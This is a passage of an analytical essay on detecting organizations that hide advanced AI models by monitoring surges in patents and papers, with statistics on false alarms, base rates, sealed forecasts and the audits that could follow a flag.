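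A company is least likely to patent the inventions that would reveal most about a hidden model, such as methods the model found for training its successor. Finnegan's *AI Patent Surge Signals Broader Global and Industrial Reach* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, makes the general point that no report will ever count the inventors who chose secrecy.

### Why applications don't mention AI

US patents must name human inventors. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) tells examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. The test is whether a person conceived the invention, meaning they formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in their own mind.

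The USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so applicants who don't mention AI are rarely asked about it. Crediting a model with the central idea raises doubt about whether any human conceived it, and the patent is invalid if no one did. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document what people contributed and to avoid naming AI systems in application materials.

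Patent applicants tend not to disclose their use of AI, while more and more mathematicians acknowledge it in their papers. Inventors have a stronger reason to keep quiet, because admitting to using a model puts the patent at risk rather than just causing some embarrassment. Since nearly every applicant has this reason, the fact that an application doesn't mention AI doesn't change the probability that a hidden model was used.

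The human contribution may not have to be large. The guidance withdrew a more detailed framework from February 2024, and Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions* suggests that recognizing a valuable AI output and pursuing it may now be enough. If a hidden model proposed 50 chip designs and an engineer saw that one was promising, the engineer might qualify as the inventor, and the application would look like any other.

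The rule does let an analyst count applications per named person. Someone who filed one patent in ten years and then appeared on 40 in one year, in several unrelated fields, would deserve a closer look. But if choosing among a model's suggestions makes someone an inventor, a company can honestly name a different employee on each of 40 applications.

The records of human contributions that Morgan Lewis recommends could eventually provide some ground truth, because they may also show which model people were using. A company could have to produce these records if a rival challenged the patent in court, but that would take years, and few patents are ever litigated.

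### Surges that needed no hidden model

The number of new generative AI patent families doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025, according to WIPO. A patent family groups applications for the same invention in different countries. A company whose patent output doubled over that period would only have kept pace with the field. Because patents are published after a delay, WIPO attributes the rise to the research boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

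The largest surge came from SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment company. WIPO credits it with 2,985 generative AI patent families, nearly all filed in 2023 and published in 2025, which makes it the world's largest owner of generative AI patents. Any monitoring system based on patent counts would have flagged the company, but nothing in WIPO's account suggests that SoftBank had a model ahead of the public ones in 2023. WIPO ties the filings to a company-wide investment in AI, including data centers and a Japanese language model. Japan's total rose from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, but without SoftBank the 2025 figure would have been roughly 850.

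A change in company policy can also sharply reduce patent counts. IBM received more than 8,600 US patents in 2021 and just under 2,200 in 2025, a fall of about three quarters. IFI CLAIMS attributes this to a decision to concentrate on a few areas, and cautions against reading it as a decline in invention. If IBM reversed that decision, its count could quadruple even if it had developed no new AI model.

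There is no settled definition of "AI patent". IFI CLAIMS counts 209,518 AI applications worldwide in 2025 and classes 23% of them as generative AI. WIPO, working partly from IFI CLAIMS data, counts more than 435,000 AI families and classes 8.7% as generative. The two also disagree about OpenAI. WIPO reports that OpenAI held 35 filings in total in late 2025, while IFI CLAIMS reports 35 for that year alone.

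Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, tested the classifier behind the USPTO's AI patent dataset against patents that people had labeled by hand. Only 40.5% of the patents it flagged were about AI (its precision), and it found only 37.5% of the AI patents (its recall). The two errors nearly cancel in the total count, which is 93% of the true number (0.375/0.405). They may not cancel for a single company, whose count could rise because its lawyers started using different words. Fang and colleagues built a better classifier, with 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall, so an analyst can reduce this problem by applying one accurate classifier to every year's patents.

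### Drug and materials companies

A surge in patent filings would be easier to see at a company that depends on patents, such as a drug or materials firm. Secrecy doesn't protect a drug once it is on sale, because a competent chemist can work out what is in it. Waiting to file is also risky, because a rival who files first may get the patent. A drug company that used an undisclosed model to find more good molecules would therefore have a strong reason to file patents on them soon.

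Its counts are also large enough to distinguish a real rise from chance. For a firm that files 200 applications a year, a 39% rise the next year would occur by chance only about once in 5,000 times. A similar percentage rise at OpenAI, from 27 to 38, would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

WIPO's figures can't show whether companies are using undisclosed AI to find new drugs. Its category for molecules, genes and proteins had 523 patent families in 2023, 397 in 2024 and 766 in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 2% of that year's generative AI total, and Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) remarks on how little of WIPO's report covers the life sciences. But the category covers patents on AI methods for designing molecules. If a model found a new drug, the patent would normally claim the drug, and WIPO would have no reason to count it as an AI patent. An analyst would have to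 follow each firm's ordinary chemical patents instead.

The 39% in the example comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper that seemed to show this kind of surge. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted it in November 2024. It described a large, unnamed American company that had given an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists in randomly timed stages. The scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Random timing would have avoided the dating error that undermined the preprint studies, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work.

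A computer scientist with experience in materials research then raised doubts with Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to MIT. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. MIT did not publish its findings, citing student privacy. An analyst therefore cannot use the 39% figure as evidence, even with caution.

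The claim about patents was one of the few that outsiders could have checked if the paper had named the company. The paper dated the first stage of the rollout to 2022, so the extra applications should have begun to appear in public records by late 2023, a year before the paper came out.

No known study has since replaced the paper with a reliable estimate of how much AI changes a company's patent filings. The national total gives a rough hint. If AI had raised filings by 39% for even a fifth of US applicants in fiscal 2025, and nothing else had changed, the total would have risen by about 8%, but it rose by 2%. Filings may not keep pace with inventions, though, because each application costs thousands of dollars in lawyers' fees. A company with a fixed budget may use AI to find better ideas and still patent the same number. The models have also improved a great deal since that fiscal year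 ended in September 2025.

A company could start using a stronger model without filing more patents if its patent budget stayed the same. Chemical patents often claim a general formula that covers thousands of related compounds, so a drug company whose model found ten times as many promising molecules could file broader applications rather than more of them. It could also file through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. A rise in one firm's filings would be weak evidence of an undisclosed model if filings also rose at rivals using public models.

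## A surge alarm applied to a thousand organizations

SoftBank's patents would have set off an alarm even though no hidden model was behind them. Anyone monitoring many organizations would constantly run into such false alarms, so an alarm's value depends largely on how often it is wrong. This section uses the example of an imaginary program that counts the papers of 1,000 organizations every quarter. Most of the numbers in the example are invented, but studies of very productive authors, fraudulent papers and emerging research topics help show which are realistic.

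### Setting the threshold

The simplest alarm goes off when an organization's count for the quarter reaches a threshold *c*. If the count follows a Poisson distribution with an average of λ papers a quarter, the chance of a false alarm is

$$P(X \geq c) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{c-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

An analyst who will accept a false alarm in about 2% of quarters has to set very different thresholds for small and large organizations:

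| Average papers a quarter | Threshold | Rise needed | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 125% | 2.1% | 15% |
| 20 | 30 | 50% | 2.2% | 52% |
| 200 | 230 | 15% | 2.0% | over 99.9% |

The small laboratory must more than double its output before an analyst can distinguish the change from luck. These figures also assume that the analyst knows each organization's true average. If the analyst estimates it from the previous four quarters and sets the alarm at one and a half times the estimate, the false alarm rate for the middle row rises to about 4%, because some estimates will come from unusually quiet years.

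A threshold for single quarters can miss a long, moderate rise. Suppose an organization that averages 20 papers a quarter publishes 28 in each of four quarters. No quarter reaches the threshold of 30, but the chance of publishing at least 112 papers in a year when the average is 80 is only about 1 in 2,400.

Burst detection can catch this. The program assumes that an organization is always in one of two states, for example a normal state with 20 papers a quarter and a burst with 30. It scores each count *x* by how much better the burst explains it:

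$$\text{score} = \ln \frac{P(x \mid 30)}{P(x \mid 20)} = x \ln 1.5 - 10$$

A quarter with 28 papers scores 1.35, and an ordinary quarter with 20 scores −1.89. Switching between states carries a penalty, so one high quarter isn't enough to register as a burst. With a penalty of 4.6, equivalent to requiring odds of 100 to 1, the program flags a burst after four quarters of 28 papers, when the total reaches 5.41.

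Change-point detection doesn't require the analyst to choose the size of the burst. The program tries every possible date for a break, fits one average before it and another after it, and keeps the date whose averages best fit the counts. Trying many dates makes it more likely that one will look like a break by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter than for a date chosen in advance. The gap between the two averages will also tend to exaggerate the change, much as dating AI adoption from the first flagged paper did in the preprint studies.

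### Real output is less regular

Real papers come in clusters, and a few people write a large share of them. *Too much of a good thing?* examined 163,993 researchers in four medical fields and found that 99% of them had fewer than 20 publications over five years. The 40 most prolific had a median of 93, or nearly five a quarter. If one of them joined an organization that usually publishes 20 papers a quarter, its expected count would rise by about 23%.

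Very high output can also be brief. *Prevalence of hyperprolific authors in sports medicine and musculoskeletal health* identified 222 extremely productive authors between 2020 and 2024, and 103 of them reached that level in only one of the five years.

Statisticians often replace the Poisson model with a negative binomial distribution, which allows the counts to vary more. Suppose the variance is three times the mean, instead of equal to it as in the Poisson model. An organization averaging 20 papers will reach 30 by chance in 11.5% of quarters, more than five times as often as the Poisson model predicts. The analyst has to raise the threshold to 39 to bring the false alarm rate back to 2%.

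The higher threshold also misses more real surges. If a hidden model raised output by 55%, the Poisson alarm would catch it in about 60% of quarters. With the more variable counts and the threshold of 39, the alarm would catch it in about 21%.

### Three true alarms and twenty false ones

Suppose the program nevertheless catches 60% of organizations with hidden AI each quarter and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Of the 1,000 organizations, five have hidden AI. The program will correctly flag 0.6 × 5 = 3 of them and wrongly flag 0.02 × 995, or about 20, of the rest. The positive predictive value is

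$$PPV = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.005 \times 0.6}{0.005 \times 0.6 + 0.995 \times 0.02} = 13\%$$

where π is the base rate, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. So 87% of the flagged organizations have nothing to hide, although the program is right about 98% of the innocent ones.

False alarms accumulate over the year. If quarters were independent, an organization without hidden AI would have a 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% chance of being flagged at least once, so the program would flag about 77 such organizations. It would also flag nearly all five organizations with hidden AI, but they would make up only 6% of the year's list. In practice, quarters are not independent. An organization that publishes nothing will never be flagged, and one that has grown through a merger may be flagged four quarters in a row.

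Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change | True alarms a quarter | False alarms a quarter | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 20 | 13% |
| Detection rate 90% | 4.5 | 20 | 18% |
| Detection rate 30% | 1.5 | 20 | 7% |
| 50 organizations have hidden AI | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| 1 organization has hidden AI | 0.6 | 20 | 3% |
| False positive rate 0.2% | 3.0 | 2 | 60% |
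| False positive rate 11.5% | 3.0 | 114 | 3% |

Making the alarm much more sensitive helps little, because most of the flags are still false. Cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten helps far more. In the last row, which applies the Poisson threshold to the more variable counts, only one flag in about 39 is a real case.

The analyst can also raise the base rate by watching fewer organizations. Few companies have the staff and computing power to build a model stronger than the public ones. If all five cases were among 20 such companies, the program would still flag three of them, with only 0.3 false alarms a quarter, and 91% of its flags would be correct. But these companies are the heaviest users of ordinary AI. If that raised their false positive rate to 20%, the program would raise three false alarms a quarter, and half of its flags would be correct.

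### Surges with ordinary causes

Is a false positive rate of 2% realistic? In August 2026 the economist Jeremy Horpedahl looked at an account on the preprint server SSRN in the name of Nicholas Polson, a statistician at the University of Chicago. Economist Writing Every Day's *Nicholas Polson Has Written Over 200 Academic Papers in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives Horpedahl's count of 258 working papers since January, including 104 in August before the month had ended. The account had averaged 22 a month from January to July. Any of the methods above would have raised an alarm, and the jump was too large to be due to chance.

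Fung (2026), in *What can one believe?*, concluded that the busy profile was probably fake because its papers had thousands of downloads but no citations, and a second profile listed only 16 papers. According to 李 and 安 (2026), in *1个月写104篇论文，这位终身教授的产出速度吓到同行*, a Chinese news report, the frequent co-author Vadim Sokolov then said that the profile was not an impersonation. He said the authors had used AI to develop ideas, notes, code and drafts, many of them years old, and conceded that they had not disclosed this consistently. Polson had not commented by late September. None of these accounts suggests that the authors had a model the public couldn't use.

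*36 Preprints Withdrawn* (Bik, 2026) describes another surge. An author named Edward Mason, who had apparently published nothing on research integrity before 2026, had 143 items on the subject on ResearchGate by December 2. Many of them criticize people who investigate scientific papers, including Bik. SSRN listed 36 of Mason's preprints and had marked them all as withdrawn by late November. Because Mason had no known earlier output in the field, almost any count would have triggered an alarm, including one designed to find newcomers to a subject.

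High output was common before AI could write papers. *Evolving patterns of extreme publishing behavior across science*, by John Ioannidis and colleagues, found 3,191 authors who had published more than 60 full papers in at least one year between 2000 and 2022. This count excludes physics, where large collaborations put every member's name on every paper. The Publication Plan's *rise in extremely productive authors sparks concern* (2024) counts 12,624 in physics.

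Grove (2026), in *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?*, describes research in which the number of people with at least 40 papers in a year grew by 66% between 2019 and 2023, from 2,517 to 4,189, while publications in general grew by 15%. Some are senior researchers credited for work they barely contributed to, and others have many collaborators. Abramo and D'Angelo (2025), in *Hyperprolific authorship*, found that hyperprolific authors' output was strongly associated with large networks of co-authors, and that their papers had more impact on average than those of their peers.

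Hyperprolific authors can cause many false alarms in an organization-level system even though they are very rare. One physician quoted by Grove estimates that about 0.1% of authors are hyperprolific. If they were spread randomly across organizations, one with 200 authors would have a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18% chance of including at least one. An alarm that a single hyperprolific author could trigger would therefore flag nearly a fifth of organizations that size.

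Grove also reports that about 80 universities more than doubled their publications between 2019 and 2023, while the number of papers with their own researchers as first authors fell. One concern is that some universities pay outside researchers to name the university as a second employer, which improves its place in rankings. Counting only papers whose first author works at the organization would remove most of these false alarms, but it would miss a company whose hidden model did the work for a paper with an outside first author.

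Some organizations' counts include papers that their staff bought from paper mills, businesses that produce fake research and sell the authorship. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites a study that attributes at least 2% of all submissions to paper mills. Journals may take years to remove such papers. *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the journal retracted the 119 papers in October 2026, during an investigation into suspected paper mills and other problems. The publisher had stopped accepting submissions in July 2025, so all of these papers had been submitted more than a year before they were retracted.

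Dolores-Cuenca worries that a future paper mill could use AI to choose important mathematical questions and solve some of them, then sell the correct papers. A surge alarm would then miss the company that owned the AI and, if it flagged anyone, would flag the buyers' universities.

Growth across a whole field causes the most false alarms, because it affects every organization at once. Reviewer3's *The Acceleration of Scientific Publishing* (2026), a company's analysis of an open database, finds that the number of articles worldwide grew 11.9% in 2025. If an organization that averaged 20 papers grew at that rate and the analyst kept the threshold at 30, the Poisson false alarm rate would rise from 2% to 7%.

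AI research is growing faster. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted 14,399 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024 and 19,800 in 2025, a rise of 37.5%. With that growth, the false alarm rate would be 34%. In mathematics, *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) reports that monthly preprints in the most affected fields had almost doubled since 2025. An organization that doubled its output along with its field would trip the alarm 96% of the time.

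The expected count should be the organization's own past output multiplied by the growth in output at similar organizations. This corrects for field-wide growth only on average. If half the organizations in a field adopt a new public model in one quarter and the rest wait a year, the early adopters will still stand out.

Limits on submissions will also distort the counts. Harlev mentions new quotas at a conference and a journal, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists a preprint cap at arXiv in its early October news. A cap hides part of any surge, and an organization that moves its extra papers to another server could seem to slow down on the first and surge on the second. Lemire (2026), a journal editor, argues in *Writing a paper is no longer a signal* that a paper no longer shows that someone put in a great deal of effort.

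### Requiring two signals

An analyst can reduce false alarms by acting only when two different signals appear, such as a surge in papers and a surge in public code. Suppose each signal detects 60% of the hidden cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If the signals are independent, both appear in 36% of the hidden cases and 0.04% of the others. That gives 1.8 true alarms and 0.4 false ones per quarter, and the positive predictive value rises from 13% to 82%.

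But ordinary AI use can cause both signals. Suppose 30 of the 995 innocent organizations have just started using public agents heavily, and each signal flags half of them. Each signal also flags 0.5% of the remaining 965, so alone it still produces about 20 false alarms. About 7.5 of the 30 heavy users will show both signals. Requiring both therefore gives 1.8 true alarms and 7.5 false ones, a positive predictive value of only 19%. Adding the second signal loses 40% of the true alarms and improves the predictive value very little.

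Adding a third signal would not help much if it has the same cause as the first two. Papers, code, field breadth and AI-sounding text can all increase when an organization buys more access to a public model. A commercial text detector may rarely be wrong about whether AI wrote a passage, but its results still aren't independent evidence of a hidden model.

A better second signal would be one that public AI can't easily produce, such as results that the best public models of the time repeatedly fail to reproduce. Specialists would need to run this slow, expensive test only on the 23 or so organizations that the count had flagged.

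### How to test an alarm honestly

Nobody knows the detection rate of an alarm for hidden AI, but researchers have tested similar alarms on predicting which research topics will soon surge, where they can check the results later. Khanbayov and Kurban tested one on AI research. They looked for topics that were new, fast-growing and still fairly small, and that had appeared at three or more of the five conferences. They set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, applied them to 223 topics as of 2022, and checked which topics had at least tripled by 2025.

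| | Tripled | Did not triple |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The method caught 19 of the 30 surges (63%) but also flagged 52 of the 193 topics that did not surge, a false positive rate of 27%. Many of these false alarms were topics such as federated learning, which had been growing quickly and then leveled off. Of all its flags, 27% were correct, twice the base rate of 13.5%. At those error rates, applying the alarm to 1,000 organizations with five hidden cases would produce three true alarms and 268 false ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

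Even this test benefited somewhat from hindsight. The researchers set the thresholds using the earlier data, but they chose the four criteria after studying five famous surges, including large language models and a graphics technique that took off in 2024. The criteria were therefore based partly on the period the researchers were trying to predict.

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure. Before anyone can know the outcome, the forecaster fixes the date, the list of candidates, the rule for judging success and the comparison with chance, then names exactly 20 topics. A topic succeeds if its annual paper count triples within three years and reaches 100, and fails if the count falls by at least 30%. The forecaster keeps the list private but records a cryptographic fingerprint of it in the Bitcoin blockchain, so that any later change to the list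 can be detected.

Gracia first tried several methods on biomedical papers from past years, choosing 20 topics a year for six years:

| Method | Successes out of 120 | Failures out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |
| Random choice among the company detector's candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The company's detector | 85 | 3 |

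Burst detection did far better than chance at finding topics that would surge. Picking the fastest growers produced more than twice as many failures as successes. The detector owned by Loxyn, a French company, looks best, but Gracia developed it already knowing the outcomes, and Loxyn has not published how it works. It also starts from a selected group of candidates in which surges are common, so Gracia compares it with a random choice from that group.

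The real test is six sealed lists. Five can be judged in early 2029 and the sixth in early 2030. Only the last two use exactly the detector that scored 85. Gracia has committed to calling the earlier success an artifact if the lists do no better than chance.

Several of Gracia's mistakes would be easy to repeat when monitoring organizations. An early version of the program searched author addresses for "uk" and matched Duke, Fukuoka and Milwaukee, so 31.5% of the papers it labeled British were not. One new subject heading had 1,411 papers on the day it was created, because librarians had applied it to old work. An analyst could mistake either error for a surge. Gracia also found that choosing the best combination of methods after seeing the scores gave 88 successes, while the same procedure run blind gave 82.

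An alarm for hidden AI could use the same procedure. Each quarter, the analyst would seal the full list of 1,000 organizations and the names of those flagged, and specify what would later count as confirmation, such as a company's admission that it had used an unreleased, stronger model in that quarter. Checking these flags would be harder than counting papers on a topic three years later, because an organization that never admits anything might have no hidden model or might still be hiding one.

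The analyst can estimate the alarm's false positive rate from years before AI could write papers, as with preprints and code. Today's rate is probably higher. The detection rate is harder to estimate because there are few confirmed cases. If the alarm caught three of five confirmed cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 15% to 95%.

### When organizations know the rule

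An organization with something to hide can change its behavior once it learns how the alarm works. Suppose a share *e* of the organizations with hidden AI do this successfully, so that the program flags them no more often than innocent ones. The detection rate becomes

$$s' = (1-e)\,s + e f$$

Innocent organizations have no reason to change anything, so the number of false alarms stays the same:

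| Share that evade | Detection rate | True alarms a quarter | False alarms a quarter | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 3.0 | 20 | 13% |
| 50% | 31% | 1.6 | 20 | 7% |
| 80% | 14% | 0.7 | 20 | 3% |
| All | 2% | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |

In the last row, a flagged organization is no more likely to be using advanced AI without disclosing it than one picked at random. Well before flags became that uninformative, the harm to innocent organizations' reputations would outweigh the program's benefits.

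Requiring two independent signals keeps an alarm informative but makes evasion even easier, because an organization needs to remove only one of them. If 80% did so, the program would raise about 0.4 true and 0.4 false alarms a quarter. Half of its alarms would still be right, but it would find only one hidden case every seven or eight months.

We can only guess how many organizations would try to evade the alarm. Wang and colleagues surveyed 230 publications and records on AI in scientific publishing. They found plenty of evidence that AI was increasing output and that journals were responding with new rules, but much less direct evidence of how authors adapted to those rules. A company hiding a valuable model has more at stake than most authors, so I expect it would adapt faster.

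Organizations can also remove a signal after it appears. *The incredible shrinking SSRN page* (2026) reports that Polson's page went from 259 papers to 99, then to 44, then to one, before the page disappeared. An analyst who checked only at the end of the quarter would have found nothing, so the program has to save its own copies every day.

Keeping the rule secret would slow evasion, and sealed lists would let the analyst prove later which organizations the program had flagged. But outsiders could not check a secret rule for mistakes, and an organization that wanted to dispute a flag would not know what it had to explain.

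### From a flag to a finding

A flag is a reason to look for other evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* takes a warning method used by intelligence agencies and applies it to a different AI danger, systems that escape human control. The method separates theoretical signs of trouble from documented evidence that they have occurred, and the warning level rises as the evidence spreads and different signs converge. A program looking for hidden AI could likewise separate its statistical flags from evidence that a particular model exists.

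The flag in the basic example gives odds of 3 to 20 that the organization has a hidden model. Suppose an employee then reports that it has a much stronger model in house, and that such a report is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%. If an audit then gives a result that is 20 times as likely with a hidden model as without one, the probability reaches 97%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A report from an employee who became suspicious of colleagues after reading about the flag in the news adds much less evidence than one made before the flag became news.

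Each kind of evidence also answers a different question:

- Records of computing use can show that an organization is running AI on a large scale for its own staff, but not that the model is better than the public ones.
- A staff report, ideally backed by logs, can establish that a stronger model exists and when people got access to it.
- An audit can compare the internal model with public ones and check whether staff used it for the work that triggered the flag.

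For the audit, inspectors could give the problems behind a sample of the flagged papers to the internal model and to the best public model available in the month the organization did the work, with the same computing budget. If the public model solved them just as well, the papers would no longer be a reason for suspicion. If only the internal model solved them, and the logs showed that staff had used it before writing the papers, that would be strong evidence that it contributed to the work. Inspectors would still have to check whether the organization had already disclosed this.

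Unlike nuclear inspectors, outsiders have no right to visit a flagged company, so it can refuse them. A refusal would be weak evidence of a hidden model, since most companies would rather not show their logs to outsiders.
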